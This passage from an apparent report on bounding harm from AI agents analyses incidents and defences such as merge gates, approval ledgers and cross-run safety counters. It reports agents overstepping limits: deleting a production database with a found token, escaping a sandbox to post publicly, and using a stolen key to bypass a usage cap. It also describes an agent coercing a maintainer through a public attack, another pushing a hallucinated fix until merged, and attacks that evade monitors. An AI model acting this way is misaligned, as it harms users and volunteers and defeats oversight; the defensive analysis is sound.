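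Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice clear. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because those options restrict only where a token works, and a token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site.

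The agent also had a written rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't cover it. The rule about writing code in the DN42 case had a similar gap. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But a worst-case bound has to allow for wrong guesses, and the token gave the agent enough access to delete the database.

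On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours and says Crane confirmed on Monday that the missing data was back.

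PocketOS couldn't have included that recovery in a worst-case bound. More than a day after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. The same mistake can now be reversed if somebody notices within two days and the agent's token can't shorten the delay.

### Why a separate branch doesn't isolate the machine

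A repository host can restrict an agent's pushes to one branch, but it cannot stop the agent from opening a file elsewhere on the disk or sending a request to another company.

An agent on a developer's own computer often runs under the developer's user account. Unless something else restricts it, it can then read:

- files from other projects, including any tokens in them
- passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs
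- saved logins for command-line tools

The agent may be able to reach the company's internal network, where some services accept requests from any machine that connects. Giving the agent a new branch, or even a fresh copy of the repository in another folder, does not remove this access.

A separate virtual machine with no stored credentials would have kept the domain token away from the PocketOS agent. The MJ Rathbun agent already had a separate machine, but it caused harm through its own accounts. An operator therefore has to restrict both what an agent can find on its machine and what it can do with the accounts it is given.

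### Listing every credential and connection

An inventory for a worst-case bound should start from the machine. A list based on the agent's task would have missed the domain token, because the task had nothing to do with domains. The operator can draw up the list in five steps:

1. Log in as the user account that runs the agent, and search for every token, key and saved login it can read.
2. Look up what each credential permits at the service that issued it. Its name and original purpose are poor guides.
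3. List every server the agent can reach, inside and outside the organisation, and note which ones accept text, files or commands.
4. Find out whether any of these credentials or connections gives access to further credentials, and add those to the list.
5. Remove whatever the task doesn't need, then repeat the search.

The fourth step may take several rounds. Let *K*₀ be the credentials on the machine, and let *K*₁ be those plus any that the agent could obtain by using them. The operator continues to *K*₂, *K*₃ and so on until a round adds no credentials. The set *A* in the formula for worst-case harm must include everything the agent could do with the final set of credentials.

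Suppose the machine holds only a token for reading a private repository. A file in that repository contains a cloud key, and the cloud account stores the password to a customer database. An operator who stops at *K*₀ would conclude that the agent can disclose source code, but would miss that by *K*₂ it can also disclose the customer database.

Connections need a separate list because some require no credential. A website that accepts anonymous uploads can receive a private file from any machine that can reach it. Open internet access also lets an agent contact people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. The institute now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

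An inventory of the agent's routes also depends on the barriers around the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, got past its sandbox and opened a pull request on public GitHub. The operator should record which barrier blocks each unwanted route and what the agent could reach if that barrier failed.

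Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations. Abdelwahab says this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", but the restrictions apply only to that connection. An agent could bypass them with an old, unrestricted token stored on the same disk.

### Harm to reputations and volunteers' time

The matplotlib article may have cost the agent's operator almost nothing, and matplotlib lost no code or data. Counting only money, code and data would miss nearly all the harm.

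Time is the easier part to estimate. If 50 people follow a discussion and each spends two minutes reading an agent's comment, the comment uses 100 minutes of their time. Ten such comments use almost 17 hours. In general:

- reading time = number of posts × readers per post × minutes per reader

An operator can limit the first factor but has little control over the second, because anyone can read a public post. The formula also leaves out replies. Shambaugh spent hours drafting his own account on the day the article appeared and then wrote three more posts.

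Friendly messages from agents also take up people's time. Willison recalls that agents in the AI Village project sent unwanted "acts of kindness" to well-known open-source developers two months before the attack on Shambaugh. He considered the attack significantly worse because it was an attempt to coerce someone into accepting code.

Harm to a reputation is harder to measure because it depends on who believes the article and what they do next. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. His estimate doesn't come from a survey, and commenters may not be typical readers, but it suggests that a correction published elsewhere doesn't reach everyone who saw the accusation.

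Other people can also add to the harm. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the incident in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and admitted that an AI tool had produced them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) includes the site's retraction among its reports. The agent didn't write those quotations, so no limit on its posts could have capped the number of false statements that followed.

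Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an AI agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and he had the time and knowledge to answer publicly. He says his response has worked so far. A less prepared person could have suffered more from the same article, so his experience doesn't set an upper limit on the harm.

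For these reasons, the reputation entry in a list of worst-case harms shouldn't have a dollar figure. The operator can instead state how many public posts the agent can make, where they can appear, whether they can name people, and how quickly someone can take them down.

### Restricting where and how often an agent can publish

An allowlist of destinations, like the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS if it had excluded Railway's servers, even after the agent found the token. It would not have helped if the agent needed to contact Railway for its ordinary work.

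A list of permitted websites would also have been too coarse for MJ Rathbun. The agent kept its site on GitHub's web hosting service and used the same GitHub command-line tool to publish articles and open pull requests, so an operator who allowed all of GitHub would have allowed both. The list has to specify actions as well as destinations, such as pushing to one fork and opening pull requests in one project. A program outside the agent has to check each request against the list.

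A ceiling on public posts limits repetition. It should cover articles, comments, pull request descriptions and any other text that strangers can read. The example agent's settings limit its pull requests but not its comments, and the agent can also publish an article by pushing a text file to its fork.

Even a ceiling of one post would have allowed the article about Shambaugh. Preventing a harmful first post requires a ceiling of zero for free text, so that every post waits until a person releases it. This works only if the person reads the text, and MJ Rathbun's operator regularly told the agent not to ask. For routine pull requests, the operator could instead restrict the agent to a fixed form with fields for the file, the fault and the test result. A form leaves much less room for an attack on someone's character, although the proposed code could still contain one in a comment.

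Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that identify AI agents and make their operators traceable and liable. He contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, whose readers knew whom to blame and whose reporter apologised. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes, with some hesitation, that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline anyone who used agents to write their profession's exams. An open-source project has less power over a stranger with a GitHub account.

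Naming an agent's operator may lower expected harm, because an operator who could be blamed may be more careful. But it doesn't make any harmful action impossible, and a dishonest operator can give a false name. A working contact address can also help bound the harm after a complaint, if the operator promises to stop the agent within a fixed time. With a ceiling of two posts in any 24 hours, an agent can publish at most two more posts if its operator stops it within a day. The same ceiling would have allowed twelve posts over the six days that MJ Rathbun kept running after its article.

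## The Anaconda installer: a wrong fix that a human merged

In May 2026 an apparent AI agent got an incorrect fix into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora Linux. It answered a maintainer's objections until the maintainer merged the change. Unlike the attacker at Trivy, it didn't need to steal a project token or exploit a workflow.

### What the account did

Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, described the problem on 27 May in a message to the project's development and testing lists. He addressed it to a contributor whose account seemed to be running "some kind of agentic AI system" to resolve bugs. His evidence came mostly from the account's history in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker.

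The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although the contributor apparently maintained none of the affected packages and so couldn't fix them in Fedora. It had closed some bugs as soon as it proposed a fix to the project that writes the software, before Fedora had adopted it. It had closed others as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that only repeated the reporter's description. In one case it blamed the computer's firmware and told the reporter to try a driver from an Intel repository, which Williamson called difficult and potentially problematic advice.

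None of this required a merge. If an agent wrongly closes a bug, the people who could fix it may stop looking at it. A user who follows bad advice about drivers may break a working computer. An operator's list of write actions should therefore include both comments and changes to a bug's status.

The Anaconda pull request added split_lock_detect to a list of options that the installer preserves. The option controls how the Linux kernel reacts to a particular kind of inefficient memory access. According to the pull request, the change would avoid a crash. Eric Sandeen, a participant in the discussion on Fedora's development list, read the kernel code and found that the default was already just to warn. He couldn't tell where the claim about a crash had come from. Sandeen said he wasn't an expert, but he understood Williamson to have concluded that the link to the reported bug was a hallucination.

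According to Williamson, the account's generated replies "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", though the maintainer may have had other reasons.

The agent also worked outside Fedora. Tutorial of Life's *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026) lists pull requests to an image viewer, an audio program, the LXQt desktop's tool for granting administrator rights, and openSUSE's command-line tool for building packages. The post is an AI-assisted retelling of an article by LWN, a Linux news site. LinuxBot's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reposts the opening of that article, which confirms that other projects accepted some of the agent's changes.

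### Which changes shipped in version 45.5

Martin Kolman, an Anaconda maintainer, told the list on 28 May that the project had reverted the pull request. Another developer asked whether any update containing the patch had reached Fedora's repositories. Kolman found that "2 of those PRs" had gone out in Anaconda 45.5 two days earlier. He suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution and said the project could make a new one the next day from its main branch, which no longer contained either change.

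Kolman didn't name the two pull requests. Tutorial of Life says the split_lock_detect change was in 45.5. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* and Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* both describe the two pull requests as related to that change. The wrong fix was probably one of the two, since Kolman was answering a question about that patch.

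The dates are clearer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Anaconda 45.5 comes out with two of the account's changes |
| 27 May | Williamson writes to the mailing lists |
| By 28 May | The maintainers revert the changes on the main branch |
| 2 June | Anaconda 45.6 comes out without the wrong fix, according to Tutorial of Life |

Tutorial of Life also dates the revert itself to 2 June, but Kolman had already linked to it on 28 May. A published build therefore contained the account's changes for up to a week, although the revert had removed them from the source code after about two days.

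Nobody in the thread reported a damaged installation, and preserving a kernel option is unlikely to have caused one. But the maintainer merged the change despite having raised objections to it. The project reverted it only after Williamson had looked through the account's behaviour in Bugzilla, a separate system. If the account hadn't been active there, he might never have looked at the pull request.

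### The claim of stolen credentials

About an hour and a half after his first message, Williamson told the lists that the contributor blamed compromised credentials and denied running the agent. The contributor's reply, which Williamson (2026) quotes, repeated this and said he had regained access to his GitHub and Fedora accounts. Williamson advised everyone to treat all the account's actions with suspicion.

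Nobody has publicly confirmed who ran the agent. According to Tutorial of Life, Williamson traced suspicious activity back to 7 April and noticed that a later message in the contributor's name came from an hour-old GitHub account, in a style unlike the contributor's earlier writing. An intruder might still have been writing in the contributor's name, or the contributor might have opened a new account after losing the old one. In June, LWN called the motive a mystery and reported that Fedora had revoked the account's group privileges.

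A stolen account makes a reviewer's job harder, because reviewers judge a change partly by who sent it. It also defeats rules that rely on the sender's honesty. According to It's FOSS, Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions holds the human contributor fully accountable and requires them to disclose AI use. An intruder would have no reason to comply, and the policy would wrongly hold the account's owner accountable.

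Stealing the account of someone who can merge would be more serious. A repository host enforces a merge gate by checking credentials, so a thief with a maintainer's credentials can merge too. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, wrote on the Fedora list that anyone who takes over a Fedora packager's account can push malware "more or less directly to users". He still hadn't turned on two-factor authentication for his own Fedora account, because it worked badly with his desktop software and he would need an administrator to turn it off again.

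Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, argued that Fedora should make the second factor compulsory, as GitHub had in 2023. Williamson agreed, at least for the most trusted packagers, even if the user experience was bad. The requirement would make it harder for a thief to impersonate a maintainer but might not have prevented this incident. Fabio Valentini pointed out that the agent acted through Bugzilla and GitHub, which have separate accounts. If someone took over the contributor's GitHub account, GitHub's requirement didn't stop them.

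### A limit that depends on the reviewer

An agent that can't merge has no action in *A*, the set of action sequences open to it, that changes the original code directly. If nobody ever merged its proposals, the harm from its code in the original would be zero whatever it wrote. Once a person may merge them, the bound depends on that person. Let *M* be the set of changes that the reviewer would accept, including any that the agent could talk them into. Then:

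- worst-case harm through the merge = the largest harm that any change in *M* could do

An operator who claims that the gate keeps out all harmful code has to assume that *M* contains nothing harmful. This assumption can fail in three ways.

A reviewer may not pay enough attention to the change. The Anaconda maintainer did read the proposal closely enough to object.

The reviewer may also lack the expertise to judge a proposed change. This one concerned an installer, but testing its claim required some knowledge of the kernel. Sandeen found the flaw after a quick look at the kernel code, so that knowledge wasn't especially rare, but nobody had applied it during the review.

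Finally, a reviewer with well-founded doubts may still give way. Refusing a contributor takes effort, particularly when every objection gets another long, plausible answer. An agent can write these answers in seconds without tiring, while a volunteer maintainer may have only an evening to spare. On Williamson's account, the Anaconda maintainer gave way to ordinary technical argument. The matplotlib maintainer held out even though the agent attacked his reputation.

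An operator can limit the last of these pressures. Williamson suggested that an agent should not change the state of bugs, assign them to its own account or make confident assertions until a knowledgeable person has reviewed the action. A ceiling on replies, which the example agent lacks, would also help. If an agent may reply only once on each pull request, an unconvinced maintainer can close it without facing more rebuttals.

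Repeated attempts also make a mistake more likely. Suppose a reviewer accepts a harmful change with probability *q*, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *k* harmful changes gets through is:

- 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* were 5%, three pull requests would give a 14% chance and twenty would give 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer who catches one bad change will probably distrust the next, and an attacker who reads the reviewer's objections can write a more convincing one.

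An attacker may also begin with good changes. Kolman compared the Fedora incident to the attack on xz, a compression library, in which someone spent about two years earning trust with useful contributions before planting a backdoor. He didn't claim that the Fedora agent was preparing such an attack, but thought that an automated attack might look very similar at this stage. Each accepted fix could make *M* larger, because people check a trusted contributor's work less carefully.

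### How people review agents' pull requests

Studies of real projects give some idea of how much attention reviewers pay to agents' code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people. The agents' requests came from AIDev, a public dataset, and were all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The human requests came from projects that had also received agents' requests. Both groups date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were older than those in use today.

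The review data cover only pull requests by agents, and only some of those, from 5.4% for OpenAI's Codex to 51.2% for Copilot. Copilot's pull requests received the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Those by Codex and Devin, another coding agent, typically received one or two quick reviews. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the others. They were much larger, which may explain the wait.

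Kraishan then looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Merged | Median lines changed | Reverted after merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would easily explain. The figures don't support a general claim that reviewers let through worse code from agents than from people.

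They don't show that more review works better either. Copilot's pull requests drew the most reviews, yet projects reverted them about as often as human work, while Codex's drew fewer reviews and had the lowest revert rate. Kraishan warns that users may choose different agents for different tasks. A spelling correction needs little review and is rarely reverted, so an agent that receives many such tasks will have few reviews and few reverts.

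Reviewers seem more cautious when a change concerns security. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the same 33,596 agent requests for security terms, checked the matches by hand and kept 1,293. Projects merged a smaller share of these than of the other requests and took longer to review them. But complexity and wordiness predicted rejection better than explicit security topics did.

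That last result is a problem for anyone relying on a merge gate. An attacker would probably choose a short, simple change with an uninteresting title, like the Fedora account's addition of a single option to Anaconda's list. Extra caution about security also helps only if the reviewer recognises that a change affects security.

Siddiq and colleagues also cite a smaller comparison by Watanabe and colleagues across 157 projects, in which reviewers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Reviewers do refuse some of what agents send, but they may have refused sound changes that a project didn't want and accepted harmful ones that nobody has noticed.

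### How often a reviewer misses a harmful change

None of these measurements gives *q*, the probability that a reviewer accepts a harmful change. Merge rates mix good changes with bad ones, and waiting times include hours when nobody was reading. The number of reviews doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

Revert rates come closest, but they count only changes that somebody later undid. A successful backdoor would appear in Kraishan's table as a merged change that nobody reverted. Kraishan found reverts by reading commit messages, so the count also misses faulty code that someone rewrote without calling it a revert. The count can include harmless changes that a project reverted because its plans changed.

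Permission prompts raise the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. That may suggest that people stop reading the prompts, but it would also be a sensible rate if at least 93% of the requests were harmless. We can't tell how many approvals were mistakes without knowing how many requests were harmful.

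To measure *q* directly, researchers would have to mix changes with known faults into reviewers' ordinary work, without identifying them, and count how many the reviewers accepted. GitHub's test on known bugs followed part of this design, but its reviewers were AI models. A test of human reviewers would have to reproduce their usual workload and the agent's persistence. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual, and those who can close the pull request without an argument avoid the pressure that apparently led to the Anaconda merge.

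Even if reviewers caught all 100 planted faults in such a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate would apply only to faults like those in the test. An attacker would look for a different kind, so a worst-case bound can't assume that *q* is zero for every change.

### Tying the decision to the merge

A merge gate can also fail because the software doesn't make the merge depend on the reviewer's decision. For example, an agent might hold a credential that lets it merge code while a person reviews that code in another program. A log may record the reviewer's approval, but the agent could merge without it.

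Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that makes the merge depend on a record of the decision. For a pull request, it works as follows:

1. The system fixes the version of the approval policy that will apply.
2. It collects the evidence that the policy requires, such as the changed lines and test results, and stores exactly what the reviewer will see.
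3. The reviewer approves the change, edits it or rejects it.
4. The system adds the decision to a ledger, a record that programs can extend but not alter. The entry includes a hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
5. A separate program, the only one with the credential to merge, compares the ledger entry with the code about to be merged, the policy and the steps that the workflow took. It refuses to merge if anything fails to match.

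The agent never holds the merge credential, so it can't skip the fifth step. An attacker who controls the agent can prevent a merge but can't forge an approval, as long as the ledger and the merge program are secure. The design therefore requires keeping the merge credential out of the agent's reach, which many current setups don't do. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools on a developer's machine typically run commands with the developer's own credentials within reach. An agent there could use them to merge directly, just as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found to delete a volume.

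The researchers haven't tested the design in a working project. They ran the check for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults, and it classified all of them correctly. They also reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. The original content was available in 252,386 cases, and its hash matched in all of them. These results show that the checks behave as intended on data of this kind, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

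The design can also reuse an earlier approval when the same change comes up again under the same policy, but this would save reviewers little time on code. Among 33,056 agent pull requests, exact matches would have avoided 0.9% of reviews. Also letting documentation changes through without review would have raised that to 8.5%, though the human reviewer had decided differently in about 1% of the skipped cases.

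A similar rule for translations performed badly. It skipped review of short passages from supposedly low-risk subjects if they passed automatic checks, but people had edited roughly 63% of the machine translations it would have let through. The ledger showed which rule had caused the disagreements, so an owner could switch that rule off.

Guarded Commits would probably not have kept the wrong fix out of Anaconda. The maintainer who merged it was entitled to do so and had seen the arguments for it, so the system would have recorded the decision and carried it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a valid approval doesn't show that the reviewer was right. The stored evidence could still have helped Williamson afterwards to see what had persuaded the maintainer and to look for other merges that relied on similar claims.

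### Why an approval must lapse when the code changes

A reviewer approves specific lines of code, but the agent can keep pushing commits to the pull request's branch afterwards. Suppose a maintainer approves a three-line fix at 10:00, the agent pushes another commit at 10:04, and the project merges the branch automatically at 10:10. If the approval applies to the whole pull request rather than to the commit that was reviewed, the second commit reaches the original unread. *M* then contains every possible change, because the agent can get a harmless change approved and replace it before the merge.

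Approval must therefore apply only to the exact content the reviewer saw. In Guarded Commits, any change after the decision produces a different hash, which blocks the merge. If the reviewer edits the code, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only that result can be merged. Copilot's automated approvals use a simpler version of this rule, in which any new commit cancels them. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate GitHub's existing protections as a whole as partial or configurable on this point, so a project's owner should check the settings before relying on them.

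The same problem can arise without automatic merging. A maintainer may finish reading and press the merge button ten minutes later, after the branch has changed. The request to merge should specify the commit that the maintainer read, so that the host refuses the merge if the branch no longer matches it.

Whether a pull request is safe can also depend on code outside it. Wu and colleagues give the example of the command "make clean", which follows instructions in a separate file called a Makefile. Those instructions might delete temporary build files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A pull request that adds this command to a release script might be harmless when the reviewer approves it, but become destructive after someone merges a different pull request that changes the Makefile. A hash of the approved lines alone would still match, because those lines haven't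 changed.

Kolman compared the incident with xz and warned that a contributor's changes might not be harmless "if combined the right way". The example agent can open three pull requests in a run, so it could split a harmful change among three reviewers.

To prevent this, the approval has to cover the code as it will exist after the merge, and lapse if the main branch changes first. In a busy project, the main branch may change every few minutes, so this rule would make reviewers approve the same work repeatedly. A project could apply it only to files where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as release scripts and workflow files. For other files, the project would accept a small risk that the merged code differs from what reviewers approved, in return for less review work.

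If approvals lapse with each new commit, a persistent agent has another way to tire its reviewers. Even a trivial commit requires a new decision, and by the fifth request a person may approve without reading. An operator can reduce this risk by blocking the agent's pushes after it asks for review, unless the reviewer requests a change.

### Showing the reviewer what the code does

A reviewer who can see the exact code may still not foresee its effects. Wu and colleagues built Caper for a related problem, deciding whether a coding agent may run a command. Caper's approver is a language model, and it controls commands on the agent's machine rather than merges, but the experiment tests whether an approver decides better after seeing what the command did.

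Before a command runs, Caper saves the state of the agent's container, which has no internet access. It runs the command there, withholds the output from the agent and traces what the command does. It gives the approver a short report on the files changed, any attempted connections to other machines, and any passwords or keys that the command read. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why the approver rejected the command.

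The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a user asks for something ordinary but the tool that does it secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without an approver, 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% with the best of six existing systems. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 19.7% without an approver, 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

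When the same approver saw the conversation and the command but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Adding the report reduced that to 1.0%. An approver that can't tell the two versions apart has to be either too strict or too lenient, and so does a human reviewer who can't run the code.

Better evidence didn't make up for poor judgement. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the reports reduced its mistaken blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm occurred in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks with the reports and 25.5% without them. Perhaps the weaker model relied too much on reports it couldn't fully interpret. A person who sees a page of passing checks could make a similar mistake, though the experiment didn't include people.

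Caper's remaining failures also matter more in the worst case than on average. Harm still occurred in eight of the 102 tasks (7.8%), and an attacker would try to produce more cases like those eight. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the system. A harmful tool could detect that it was running in a test container and delay the damage, or spread it over several harmless-looking commands. Wu and colleagues recommend using Caper alongside a sandbox, with human review for high-stakes actions.

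For a pull request, the equivalent would be a report on how the software behaved before and after the change. The Anaconda maintainer could have asked the agent to reproduce the reported failure in a virtual machine with the old installer, then repeat the installation with the new one. If the installation had failed both times, the agent's explanations would have mattered much less. Such a test takes more work than reading one added option, but the agent can do much of it, as long as the result comes from a machine the agent doesn't control. The test would still reveal little about a backdoor that opens only on a particular date or for a particular user.

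## Runs that start further runs, and the person who releases them

A merge gate requires a person to approve an agent's changes before they enter a project's code, but it doesn't stop the agent from starting another run with fresh limits. The example agent may open up to three pull requests per run. If a program restarted it every hour, it could open 72 a day.

Some people chain agent runs together on purpose. For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers kept a coding agent working for tens of hours. Whenever the agent signalled that it had finished, their program automatically prompted it to continue. The program also restarted the session every hour, because the agent tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours. Five minutes before each restart, the program prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. A per-session limit would have reset every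 hour, while anything harmful in those files could have carried over.

### The chance of harm over fourteen runs

The formula for repeated pull requests applies to runs as well. If each run has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the runs are independent:

- chance of at least one harmful run in *N* = 1 − 0.95^*N*

If a defence works 95% of the time and each run is independent, the chance of at least one failure is 51% after fourteen runs and 99.4% after a hundred. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourteen-run figure to show how little such a defence may achieve when an agent runs repeatedly.

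The runs are probably not independent, though. A filter with fixed rules blocks the same text every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attempt. In the researchers' own tests of an ordinary defence, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of chains of five runs and 6.2% of chains of ten. If the runs had been independent, the rate for chains of twenty would have been about 12%, but it stayed at 6.2%.

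Runs can also fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, examined records in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, the instruction produced the same outside action in 84% of them. If fourteen runs always failed together, the chance of any harm would stay at 5%, but each failure would produce fourteen harmful runs at once. The expected number of harmful runs is 0.7 whether the runs fail together or independently.

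Even if the runs aren't independent, the formula can still give a minimum chance of harm. Wu, Jia and colleagues prove that it does if every run has at least a 5% chance of causing harm, whatever happened in earlier runs. An attacker who keeps finding new approaches might meet that condition. A worst-case bound needs a limit on the number of runs or on the total harm they can do, but it doesn't depend on the 5%.

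### When the limit is inside the loop

A programmer can remove an agent's turn limit by accident. Suppose an agent is limited to ten turns per run, and an outer program runs it again until its answer passes a check. If the answer never passes, the agent keeps getting another ten turns.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches code for loops of this kind. It flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 public agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. One was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts. The 68 cases are faults in code, not recorded incidents, and the tool may have missed others.

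### LoopHarness and its counter

Wu, Jia and colleagues designed LoopHarness to keep safety records across a whole chain of runs, because ordinary defences reset with each run while the agent's memory persists, including anything an attacker has put there.

After each piece of work, LoopHarness checks the irreversible actions the agent took, such as transferring money, sending email or deleting records. Fixed rules test whether each action had a valid token, stayed within the permitted scope, came from a source entitled to request it, and fell under the operator's stated goal. An action that fails any test, or that accompanies evidence of an attack, adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches a budget *B*, the loop halts and alerts the operator. Restarting the agent or restoring an older copy of its memory doesn't lower the counter.

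Let *m* be the most irreversible actions that can occur between two checks. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. At the last check that lets the loop continue, the counter is at most *B* − 1.
2. The agent can take at most *m* more irreversible actions before the next check.
3. If they all count, the next check finds a total of at least *B* and halts the loop.

The counter therefore records at most *B* + *m* − 1 actions. With *B* = 3 and *m* = 2, a check can let the agent continue when the counter is at two, and the agent can then take two more actions, for a total of four. The excess resembles the overshoot of a spend ceiling. Checking after every action would set *m* to 1 and reduce the bound to *B*.

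This part of the bound involves no AI model, so it holds even if an attacker controls both the agent and the model that checks its work. But it covers only actions that break the rules. An attacker might persuade the agent to pay an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered, and the payment could pass all four tests.

LoopHarness relies on an AI checker to catch such actions. Suppose that whenever a run contains one, the checker notices with probability at least *δ* and halts the loop. On average, there will be at most 1/*δ* such runs, including the one it catches. Each contains at most *m* of these actions, so:

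- expected unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*

If *δ* = 0.5, the last term is 2/0.5 = 4, and the total is 8.

Only the first four are a worst-case bound, since the other four are an average that a particular chain can exceed. With these values, the formula allows up to a 6% chance of ten or more actions that pass the rules but the operator would have refused. If the checker noticed only one such run in twenty, the last term would rise to 40. If an attacker found an action that the checker never recognised, *δ* would be zero and the formula would give no limit.

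To find weak cases, the researchers tried 18 variations of an attack designed with full knowledge of the system. LoopHarness stopped as few as 51% of attempts, or 39% when the checker used the same model as the agent. The researchers warn that these rates don't measure *δ*, partly because the tests covered a limited set of attacks.

The counter also returns to zero when a new chain begins. If a program started another chain after each halt, the agent could take four more counted actions every time. The guarantee therefore holds only if a person decides whether work resumes.

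### How LoopHarness performed in its own tests

The researchers tested LoopHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. They ran 1,000 attacks against each system, using five kinds of attack and chains of ten runs. By their own figures, 97.6% of attacks succeeded both with no defence and with an ordinary defence that resets after each run. The best of the other systems reduced this to 88.4%, and LoopHarness reduced it to 0.1%. Without attacks, agents completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no defence.

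These tests favour LoopHarness heavily. The researchers aimed each kind of attack at one of its five components, and four of the five kinds could be seen only in records that the other systems don't keep. One such attack resubmitted a task that the agent had already finished. The tests also used only one set of models and one random seed. On tasks not used for tuning, with attacks that left evidence inside a run, none succeeded against LoopHarness, while 6.2% succeeded against an ordinary defence. That smaller difference is probably a better guide to LoopHarness's practical value.

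Another test shows why a safety record shouldn't fade with time. A suspicious event raised a risk score to 0.8, and the system blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. In one version, the score fell by 30% with each run that had no suspicious event, to 0.56 and then 0.39. An attacker who waited one run never succeeded, but one who waited two runs succeeded 97% of the time. When the score stayed at 0.8, waiting didn't help.

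### What the counter leaves out

LoopHarness counts actions, not the harm they do, so an unwanted email and a deleted database each count as one action. The PocketOS agent deleted its company's data with one request, so even a budget of one action would not have prevented the deletion.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose charging each action to a shared budget before it takes place, based on the likely loss after any refund or repair. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. A price alert then prompted them all to buy. With individual limits alone, exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 agents it reached 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget kept exposure within the tolerance in all 300 trials.

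That result depends on correct charges, which the simulation supplied. When the charges were half the correct amount, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of trials. Resetting the budget also weakened protection here. When it renewed in each of three periods, 72% of an attack paced across them got through. A single budget for all three periods either stopped ordinary work or made no difference.

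Both designs also assume that every irreversible action passes through software that can count it. An agent may find another route, as one user reported in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum. The user had divided a job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex. One session reached its subscription's usage limit, took a key from a file in its working folder, and wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid service directly. The user found 1,917 requests and about $453 in charges for one day. Because separate programs had made the requests, none appeared in Codex's own log, and a counter based on that log would have missed them all.

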